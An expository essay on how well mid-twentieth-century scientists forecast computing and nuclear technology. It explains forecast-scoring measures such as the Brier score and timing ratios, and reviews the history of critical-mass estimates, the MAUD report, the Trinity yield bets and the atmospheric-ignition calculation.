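# How accurate mid-twentieth-century scientists were about computers and nuclear technology

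## The forecasters and how an old forecast is scored

Between the early 1940s and the late 1960s, leading scientists and engineers forecast the future of two new technologies, nuclear energy and the electronic computer. Some wrote for the public, in lectures, magazine articles and books. Others wrote secret reports for governments that had to decide whether to build a weapon or estimate how long a monopoly on it would last. Their subjects were atomic bombs, nuclear war, nuclear power, computing machines, machines that think, and automated work. Most of the dates they named have passed, so we can now compare their forecasts with what happened and ask which kinds of reasoning served them well.

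### Who made the forecasts

The earliest of these forecasts came from physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Niels Bohr worked on the project or advised it. Few people knew the relevant physics better, and because the work was secret, few outsiders could contradict them. After the war, many of them sat on government committees or campaigned for international control of the bomb, trying to prevent the arms race they were predicting.

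The computing pioneers were mostly mathematicians. Alan Turing, in Britain, described a general-purpose computing machine on paper in 1936. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American, wrote the 1945 report that explained how a computer could hold its program in memory alongside its data. Norbert Wiener of MIT founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories founded the mathematical theory of information. Von Neumann also helped design the Nagasaki bomb and joined the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1955.

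A younger group, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, founded the field of artificial intelligence around a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read several histories of the field for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). His impression was that some of the group, but not all, thought it might take only a couple of decades to reach human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

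Professional analysts came last. The RAND Corporation, which began as a US Air Force project just after the war, employed mathematicians, economists and physicists to think about future wars. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961, and in 1967 he and Anthony J. Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous products of professional futurism. Kahn and his colleagues made forecasts for a living, while the physicists and computer builders made them as a by-product of other work.

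### The two technologies in 1945 and in 1965

In 1945 the only general-purpose electronic computer was ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built between 1943 and 1945 to calculate ballistics tables for the US Army. It weighed 30 tons and performed 5,000 operations a second, about a thousand times faster than other machines of its day, according to the Centre for Computing History's *ENIAC is announced*. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* reports that operators needed many days to rewire the machine for each new problem, and that one of its nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes failed every day or two. Britain also had electronic machines, called Colossus, but they were built only for codebreaking and stayed secret for decades. The public first heard of ENIAC in February 1946. By then its users had used it to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the U.S. Army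 Medical Department's *Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer*.

The first commercial computers also had military origins. Flamm's history *Creating the Computer* describes them as direct copies or adaptations of machines that engineers had developed for military users. The United States had 240 computers in use in 1955 and 7,550 in 1961, according to Clemson University's *College and University Computers in the Southeast US, 1955-1961*, which takes the figures from a standard statistical handbook. The monthly census in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* counted 29,501 general-purpose machines from American makers installed at home and abroad on October 10, 1965, with 14,629 more on order. Customers mostly rented them. A small PDP-8 cost $525 a month, and IBM's much larger 7030 cost $160,000.

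Three nuclear explosions took place in 1945: the July test in New Mexico at 21 kilotons, Hiroshima at 15 and Nagasaki at 21, according to the Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000). There were no nuclear power stations. By the end of fiscal year 1965, the United States held 31,139 warheads, 116 fewer than at its all-time peak two years later, according to the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2016) lists 13 nuclear power reactors in the country in 1965, which supplied 0.3 percent of its electricity.

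Forecasters in 1945 had almost no data to extrapolate from, so they had to reason from physics, analogy or guesses about politics. By 1965 they could draw on twenty years of bomb production and a decade of computer sales, but only eight years of American power reactors.

### Measures of accuracy

A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making it and the date it refers to. The simplest measure of a forecaster is the *hit rate*, the share of checkable predictions that came true by the stated date. Meteorologists use the same term for the share of actual events that were forecast. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts as an example. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 days that were forecast to be dry. The hit rate is 68 percent by the definition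 used here (82 of 120 rain forecasts) and 78 percent by the meteorologists' definition (82 of 105 rainy days).

Weather forecasts can be checked against a complete daily record, so both figures are easy to calculate. No comparable record exists of technological developments between 1945 and 2000, so the hit rate covers only the predictions a writer made. A writer whose three predictions all came true has a hit rate of 100 percent, even if they overlooked thirty major developments.

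The hit rate also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and frequency. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier 1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, includes an early check of calibration, using 85 rain forecasts. It rained in 7 percent of the cases where the stated chance was below 20 percent, but in only half of those where it was 80 percent or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones but were still badly overconfident.

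The same article introduced what people now call the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $x$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90 percent and five come true. Each success adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each failure adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $(5 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.41$. A second forecaster who gives each of the same events 50 percent scores 0.25. Neither could tell which events would happen, so the first scores worse only because of overconfidence.

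For a person who always states the same probability $p$, about events that turn out to happen with frequency $q$, the score splits into two parts:

$$B = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ depends only on the events. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for bad calibration. In the example it is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which is the whole difference between 0.41 and 0.25. A forecaster who always says 90 percent scores better than one who always says 50 percent only if more than 70 percent of the events happen.

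Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He complained that under other systems it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyze the weather. Under his system, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the values used here. In his worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30 percent every time, which scores 0.21 on that scale. The difference between 0.21 and 0.095 measures what the forecasters knew beyond the average.

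The constant 30 percent is a *baseline*, a simple method to compare a forecaster's skill against. Without one, a forecaster may score well only because the questions were easy. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly worthless. For technology, the usual baselines are a poll of informed people and *trend extrapolation*, which assumes that a measured past rate of change will continue.

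A baseline need not be accurate. The American computer count grew from 240 to 7,550 in the six years to 1961, about 78 percent a year. Four more years at that rate would give roughly 75,000 machines in 1965. The census figure was 29,501, including machines abroad. The two counts are close enough to compare, since the census figures for the end of 1961 add up to 7,312 general-purpose machines. An expert's 1961 forecast of 40,000 would have been a third too high but still much closer than the trend.

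Many technology forecasts name an event and a date but give no probability. A useful measure for these is the *timing ratio*, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. If someone in 1950 expects a device by 1960 and it arrives in 1990, the ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. The same delay raises the ratio more when the predicted wait is short. An event that comes five years late has a ratio of 2 if the predicted wait was five years, but 1.1 if it was fifty. If the event has still not happened, the ratio has only a minimum value, which goes up every year.

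### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Even with these measures, it is hard to settle how good a few thousand forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were. Muehlhauser's employer wanted to know how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead, so he looked for studies that had scored large collections of them. He found only a few, and commissioned a new one. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, call assessments of this kind "almost non-existent". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that he could learn little from any of these studies, including the new one, and gives seven reasons.

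The most basic problem in scoring an old forecast is vague wording. Some forecasts are precise enough to check. A 1972 source predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the measured figure was about 370. Two forecasts from 1964 are harder to score. One was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use at some time between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and that the internet reached each of those levels in a different decade. The other was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, qualifies if playing chess well is enough, but no machine had general intelligence by 2000. A vague forecast can still be scored when every reasonable reading gives the same result, but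 often the results differ.

Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to score without reliable records of what happened. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Secrecy makes this problem worse for nuclear forecasts. The US government did not publish its official warhead total for 1965 until 2010, so nobody could check a forecast of that number against the official count before then.

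Long-range forecasters almost never state their confidence in numbers. If half of someone's predictions come true, their Brier score is 0.41 if they held each at 90 percent and 0.25 if they held each at 50 percent, as in the example above. Old forecasts tend to use words like "possibly" or "likely" instead, and readers attach very different probabilities to them. Leaving out the time period is just as serious a problem. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, illustrate this with nuclear war. A steady chance of 1 percent a year adds up to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4 percent, over a century. Two people who agree on that annual chance can therefore disagree about whether nuclear war is likely, because one is thinking of a year and the other of a century. Most mid-century forecasts therefore can't be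 given a Brier score and have to be judged by their hit rate and timing ratio.

Old forecasts also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll or trend line from the same year, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, someone who predicts only near-certainties will look brilliant. Historians can sometimes rebuild a trend line afterwards, as with the computer counts, but if nobody polled informed people in 1950, no one can do it now.

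Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could find, neither the people who ran the most prominent long-range studies nor their funders ever went back to check the results. *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes how imagining future threats during the Cold War led directly to money for weapons. The objection applies less to a physicist at Los Alamos estimating whether a bomb would work than to an author writing in 1967 about the year 2000, because the physicist would find out within a year or two, in front of his colleagues, whether he was right.

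Even if all of that were in order and one group clearly did better than another, it would be hard to say why, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. Physicists mostly forecast physical quantities and social critics mostly forecast society, so a difference in their results could come from the people, the methods or the questions. Averages over many forecasts cannot separate these causes. Tracing a single forecast from its evidence through its inference to its outcome can at least show where the reasoning went wrong, although one case is weak evidence about others.

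Muehlhauser's last worry is whether the old studies are relevant to his own organization's forecasts. His colleagues knew the research on forecasting and many had trained in calibration, which should make them better than the people in those studies, but they also wrote their questions quickly and loosely, which should make them worse. The problem is greater for anyone who wants to learn about the present from the 1950s, since Brier's article came out only in 1950 and hardly any scientists outside meteorology were scoring their forecasts.

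The evidence on long-range forecasting has improved a little since 2019. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked specialists and generalists to estimate the probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes of national borders. In the published version of the study, the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Long-range skill can therefore exist, but it may not extend to a technology that goes from one machine to tens of thousands in twenty years, because the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. They also concede that the study had small samples,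 a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule.

### Which forecasts people remember

Most writers on the subject never reach these problems because they start from a list of famous quotations. Muehlhauser noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list ones that failed badly. Either list can be worthless as evidence even if every item in it is accurate.

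An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Out of 100 forecasts, 40 come true and 60 fail, so the true success rate is 40 percent. If later writers repeat one in four of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, readers will see ten successes and three failures, and will conclude that the experts were right 77 percent of the time. If the writers prefer embarrassing failures and reverse those proportions, readers will see two successes and fifteen failures, and the apparent success rate will be 12 percent.

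Lists of failures also include some items that are not what they seem. In the best-known computer forecast, IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, is said to have estimated in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Quartz includes it in a list of wrong predictions but notes that the exact wording is disputed. TechRadar mocks a 1949 remark, which it attributes to von Neumann, that computers had reached the limits of what was possible. In the quotation as TechRadar prints it, however, the speaker hedges by warning that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in five years".

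Lists of successes can also be biased, because the scorer often has a stake in the result. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy for himself, and Dan Luu points out in an essay on futurists' methods that others repeat the figure without checking it. Kurzweil counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Counting those 12 may be fair, but someone other than the forecaster should decide that.

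The record also leaves out scientists who declined to make forecasts. Frederic Williams, who led the building of an early stored-program computer at Manchester, refused to predict anything when an interviewer asked him about the future of computing. He said he had made one computer and "I thought one out of one was a good score", a remark reprinted in Communications of the ACM. Any average over surviving forecasts therefore excludes cautious people like Williams and describes those who enjoyed predicting or were at least willing to do it.

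The best remedy is to score every prediction in a document, including the dull ones, and to read famous quotations in the original text. This produces less dramatic results than either kind of list. Holden Karnofsky (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, looked at scored predictions by three science-fiction writers of the period and found both impressive hits and embarrassing misses. He judged the record "fine" overall, but admitted that there is no clear benchmark for "fine".

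### Four verdicts on each forecast

A forecast about technology usually contains several claims, so "right" and "wrong" are too coarse for judging it as a whole. Suppose someone had predicted in 1950 that "in fifteen years the country will have a hundred electronic computers, and they will have put most office clerks out of work." Office computers did arrive, but they did not put most clerks out of work, so a friendly critic could call the forecast a hit and a hostile one could call it a miss. Separate verdicts on direction, date, scale and social effect are more informative.

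| Verdict | What it asks | The invented 1950 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did the thing happen at all, or did the change go the predicted way? | Right: computers spread |
| Date | Did it happen when the forecaster expected? | Much too slow: the United States passed 100 machines by 1955, a timing ratio of a third or less |
| Scale | Was the number, size, speed or cost about right? | Far too low: American makers had 29,501 machines installed in 1965 |
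| Social effect | Did it change work, war, politics or daily life as predicted? | Wrong: clerical employment in the United States grew |

The verdicts on a forecast can differ in any combination. Here the forecaster underestimated the machine and overestimated its effect on people. Direction is the easiest to get right by luck, since there are often only two possibilities, so a correct direction deserves less credit than a correct date or quantity. Social effect is the hardest to judge, even afterwards, because other causes are always at work. The number of American clerks might have grown even more without computers, and counting clerks can't rule that out. If a forecaster gave no date or quantity, that verdict stays blank and doesn't count for or against the forecast.

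## Calculating whether an atomic bomb would work

Unlike most forecasters, physicists who wanted to know whether an atomic bomb was possible could calculate the answer from a few measurable quantities. However, they did not have those quantities until 1939, and the most famous forecast on the subject was made earlier.

### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

A neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between two atoms, along with two or three new neutrons. If more than one of them, on average, splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. Such a chain reaction needs only about eighty doublings to spread from one nucleus to all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

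Neutrons that reach the surface of the uranium escape. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume, where the neutrons originate, by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The *critical mass* is the amount of uranium at which new neutrons replace the lost ones. A chain reaction grows above this mass and dies out below it. A surrounding layer that reflects neutrons cuts the critical mass by about half, so figures for a bare sphere are higher than those for a bomb.

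Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits easily. The two are chemically identical, so they are very hard to separate.

### Rutherford, Szilard, Fermi and Bohr

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020) re-examines this forecast along with several others. Rutherford was right about every method then known, since no known nuclear reaction would keep itself going. His forecast failed because it assumed there were no other reactions to find, and the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938.

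Leo Szilard, then living in Britain, thought of the neutron chain reaction in the same year as Rutherford's remark. It is disputed whether this happened the next morning, as in the popular story, and how much he had worked out. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard saw the military use and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. Szilard had the right mechanism but knew of no element that would sustain it. Over the next five years, only the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea. After the news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all thought of it within about a week. Fission itself was much harder to foresee. Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 and mistaken the fragments for new heavy elements.

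In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it, and said he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia. By December 1942 Fermi had the first reactor running in Chicago. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a fifty-fifty forecast (lower is better). But one forecast is not enough to tell whether he was badly calibrated.

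Bohr was right that the obstacle to building a bomb was industrial, but he greatly overestimated its size. He said in 1939 that a bomb could never be built without turning the United States into "one huge factory", and when he later saw the Manhattan Project he joked that he had been right. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, or 0.2 percent of American workers, and took 0.4 percent of national output. Isotope separation accounted for around 60 percent of the budget.

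### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that the critical mass of ordinary uranium was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector. No aircraft could have carried a bomb that heavy. Ord mislabels these figures as being for uranium-235. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, was trying to correct Perrin's work when another refugee, Otto Frisch, asked him what would happen if they considered only the lighter isotope, uranium-235.

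In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) first considered how quickly a chain reaction would release its energy. Other physicists had tried to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. But slow neutrons take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply. By then the heat would have blown the uranium apart, and the explosion would be no better than one from ordinary explosives. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction. Each would cause a fission after about 2.6 billionths of a second, so a large part of the energy would be released before the bomb flew apart.

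They then estimated the critical mass from four inputs. Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons. The metal has a density $\rho$ of 15 grams per cubic centimeter. The fission cross-section $\sigma$, which is the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron, is $10^{-23}$ square centimeters, or 10 barns in physicists' units. Finally, neutrons do not bounce off nuclei to any important extent. With $n$ nuclei per cubic centimeter, a neutron travels on average

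$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n\sigma} = 2.6 \text{ cm}$$

before it hits one. Peierls had worked out a general theory of critical size the year before. For 2.3 neutrons per fission it put the critical radius at $0.8\lambda$, or 2.1 cm, and a sphere of that radius weighs

$$M_c = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r_0^3 \rho \approx 600 \text{ grams}.$$

They suggested about 1 kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

For the energy released before expansion stops the reaction, they gave a rough formula:

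$$E = 0.2\,M\,\frac{r^2}{\tau^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{r_0}}-1\right)$$

Here $M$ is the mass, $r$ the radius, $r_0$ the critical radius, and $\tau$ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.7. The formula gives zero energy for a sphere at exactly the critical radius, and more energy above that radius if the neutrons multiply faster. For 4.7 kilograms it gives $4 \times 10^{20}$ ergs, a tenth of the total fission energy. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a 5-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They proposed obtaining the material with about 100,000 separating tubes, which together would produce 100 grams a day.

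### An estimate 77 times too low

The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, and higher for the less pure uranium in a real bomb. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, Mark Chadwick (2021) traces Frisch and Peierls's mistake to the fission cross-section. They used 10 barns, but the actual value for fast neutrons is about 1.24. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement of all collisions with ordinary uranium, and they wrongly argued on theoretical grounds that almost every collision with uranium-235 would cause fission.

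The error was so damaging because the critical mass depends on the cube of the cross-section. The radius is proportional to $1/(\rho\sigma)$, so the mass is proportional to

$$\rho \times \frac{1}{(\rho\sigma)^3} = \frac{1}{\rho^2\sigma^3}.$$

A cross-section eight times too large makes the calculated mass more than 500 times too small. Correcting that input alone would have raised the estimate from 0.6 to over 300 kilograms. Other mistakes partly offset this one. Uranium is denser than they assumed, which lowers the figure to about 200 kilograms. Most of the remaining difference from the true value comes from scattering, which they ignored. Scattering makes neutrons zigzag, which keeps them inside the sphere longer.

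Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at 600 grams instead of about 46 kilograms, but their main conclusion held because it required only that an aircraft could carry the bomb. Perrin's earlier figure was about a thousand times the true one, whereas anything from half a kilogram to a few hundred kilograms would have supported the same advice. Their argument about speed did not depend on the exact mass either. The error did matter for production, since at 100 grams a day, 600 grams takes six days to make and 46 kilograms takes fifteen months.

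British and German scientists made a much simpler but more harmful mistake when they measured how well graphite slows neutrons in a reactor. They got a wrong answer, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled graphite out. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found out and had to depend on scarce heavy water. Ord points out that the right answer was not hard to find, but after one bad measurement nobody saw a reason to repeat it. Because the measurement decided whether to use graphite at all, an error in it was enough to close off a route to the bomb.

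In Britain, James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, soon saw that 10 barns was too high. An American measurement implied about 0.4 barns, which he suspected was too low because the nucleus has a cross-sectional area of about 1.7 barns. He started new measurements at Liverpool. Estimates then kept changing for three years.

| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
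| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee (Britain) | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 30 kg, give or take 15 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 60 kg |
| 1943 | Bethe | 83 kg |
| Modern value | | 46 kg |

Some of the later figures look better than the reasoning behind them. Oppenheimer's cross-section was too high and his number of neutrons per fission too low, and these errors had opposite effects on his estimate. He also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since his own inputs give 77 kilograms. Mark Chadwick calls the closeness of the early Los Alamos estimates a lucky coincidence.

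### What a bomb would cost and when it would be ready

The memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). In November a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) agreed, calling the result "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Their numbers can be compared with those of the Hiroshima bomb, which contained 64 kilograms of uranium, 80 percent uranium-235, and exploded with the force of 15 kilotons of TNT.

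| | MAUD Committee | National Academy of Sciences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | 51 kg |
| TNT equivalent per kg | 160 tons (destructive effect) | 300 tons (energy) | 290 tons (energy) |
| Separation plant | $20 million | $50 to 100 million | At least $870 million |
| First bomb | End of 1943 | Three or four years | August 1945 |

The physics was good, but the American committee then spoiled its energy estimate by assuming that such a fast explosion would do only a tenth as much damage as TNT of the same energy. It assumed this even though it knew of a report that the British physicist G. I. Taylor disagreed.

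The timing forecasts were also good. The MAUD date has a timing ratio of about 1.65, but it was a *conditional forecast*, a claim about what will happen if something else is done. The committee warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount, and the full American effort began only in September 1942. If the time is counted from that month, the ratio is about 1.2. The National Academy's estimate, which assumed "all possible effort", was right, since the bomb took three years and nine months.

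The cost estimates were wrong by a factor of 9 to 17 in the American report and more than 40 in the British one. Errors in the estimates of critical mass explain little of this. The MAUD plant was supposed to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and by the end of the war the American plants were making slightly less, so nearly the whole error was in the price of an industrial process that nobody had yet built. Ord's comparison slightly understates the committee's error, because he gives the plant's output as ten bombs a year, while the report's figure is three a month.

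Ord considers the British estimates of mass and yield close enough for practical planning, but the cost estimates far too optimistic. Decision-makers could accept that error in wartime, since the whole American program cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending. An accurate cost estimate in 1941 might have made approval harder, though nobody can test that. Similarly, Ord says that scientists might have abandoned plutonium, the other bomb material, if they had foreseen how easily it would explode too early, even though it ended up working very well.

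The MAUD report contained a good estimate, but it had no effect on the early American program at first because Lyman Briggs, who ran the program, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two visiting Americans that pure uranium-235 had a 99 percent chance of producing an explosive reaction. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001. Chadwick assumed that separated uranium, the hardest thing to get, would be available, so his forecast isn't a simple revision of Fermi's ten percent.

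The military wanted narrower ranges than the scientists could give. General Groves, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, describes in *Groves on Making the Bomb* his dismay when leading scientists in Chicago told him in 1942 that their estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb was accurate only to within a "factor of ten". He had to plan factories without knowing how large they should be.

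Ord also credits the project with very accurate timetabling, because the uranium and plutonium bombs, which needed entirely different factories and designs, were dropped within three days of each other after three years of work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, as he partly concedes. Managers could move money to whichever bomb was falling behind, so the close timing may reflect their control over the work more than their foresight.

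### Guessing the yield at Trinity

The gun design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, seemed so reliable that Los Alamos never tested it at full scale. Plutonium needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of metal until it becomes critical. Few people trusted the implosion design without a test, so Los Alamos tested it in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, under the code name Trinity.

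In April, Groves (1945) forecast in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would yield the equivalent of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and that a gun bomb would be ready by about August 1. The Hiroshima bomb was dropped on August 6, and its yield was within that range. The official estimate for the Trinity test was lower, with a "most probable" yield of 4,000 tons as late as July 10, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*.

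Scientists also ran a betting pool on the explosion's yield in tons of TNT. Edward Teller, the physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, picked about 45,000. Science Musings (1992), using figures from the historian Richard Rhodes, reports that Bethe chose 8,000 and Oppenheimer 300, though the Los Alamos history says Oppenheimer reputedly picked 200. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he bet on about 1,000 because he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reports that Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on zero. Rabi won with 18,000, which he picked only because all the low numbers were taken when he entered.

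Herbert Anderson's radiochemical measurement put Trinity's yield at 18.4 kilotons, and *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) cites this alongside the established value of about 21 kilotons. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), Los Alamos scientists reanalyzed the original debris and got 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. The official forecast was one-sixth of that. Fermi came closer at the test itself, where he dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10 kilotons from how far they moved. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) puts his estimate at about 40 percent of the modern value.

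In *The Test*, his report to the Secretary of War, Groves called the result "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations", although Teller had bet on about twice the actual yield. Teller's guess was proportionally closer than Bethe's. Low expectations also affected the safety plans, which allowed for yields up to 20,000 tons. The explosion probably exceeded that.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

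In 1942, Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction could spread around the world. Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, calculated that this could not happen. Fermi still jokingly took bets on it just before the test.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. It dates from 1946, so it could not have reassured anyone at the Trinity test the year before. They compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would produce in hot air with the energy that electrons would radiate away. Where data were missing, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their size permits. The energy lost still exceeded the energy produced at every temperature. The margin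 shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching the dangerous range would take bombs far larger than any then planned. In the abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, they estimated that such a bomb would need a volume of over 1,000 cubic meters and added that another kind of energy loss would prevent a chain reaction even with a bomb that large.

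This claim of impossibility was much better supported than Rutherford's. He had generalized from the reactions he knew, while they put an upper limit on what the most likely reactions could do. They also admitted that their list might be incomplete. They saw a remote chance that some less simple form of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work highly desirable.

Trinity was a weak test of the calculation. Even if the risk of destroying the world had been one in a hundred, the world would very probably have survived, and someone who had stated that risk would have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. If the world had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to score the forecast. Confidence in the forecast therefore has to come from the quality of the argument.

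### What the famous denials prove

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses Rutherford and Fermi to argue that when eminent scientists call a technology impossible or distant, we should take their doubts seriously but not bet our lives on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had used the same cases earlier. Both also cite Wilbur Wright, who recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird agrees with their broad conclusion but thinks the cases are less clear-cut than they suggest.

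Rutherford's remark may have been a *self-defeating forecast*, one that leads people to prevent it from coming true. Ord says in a footnote that its confident pessimism irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. Aird at first thought this made the failure less surprising. A commenter replied that it makes the failure worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to provoke the discovery, and if expert denials regularly backfired they would be more dangerous than random errors. Aird largely conceded this.

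Rutherford may also not have meant what he said. Ord cites the historian John Jenkin's 2011 suggestion that Rutherford foresaw a weapon and was hiding his view. Ord replies that the public statement would still have been untrustworthy. That is true, but as Aird argues, the case would then show that experts may conceal dangerous ideas, and would provide little evidence about how well they forecast when they are candid.

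The dispute about Fermi concerns his ten percent estimate. Aird thinks Fermi may have been well calibrated but unlucky, and that the main failure was in communication, since most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than ten percent. One commenter answered that a listener who hears only the words is misled whether or not Fermi was well calibrated. The commenter also argued that if Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one, he lacked most of the information needed for a good forecast. Both points are fair, but they are reasons not to rely on any forecast made so early, including a confident prediction of success.

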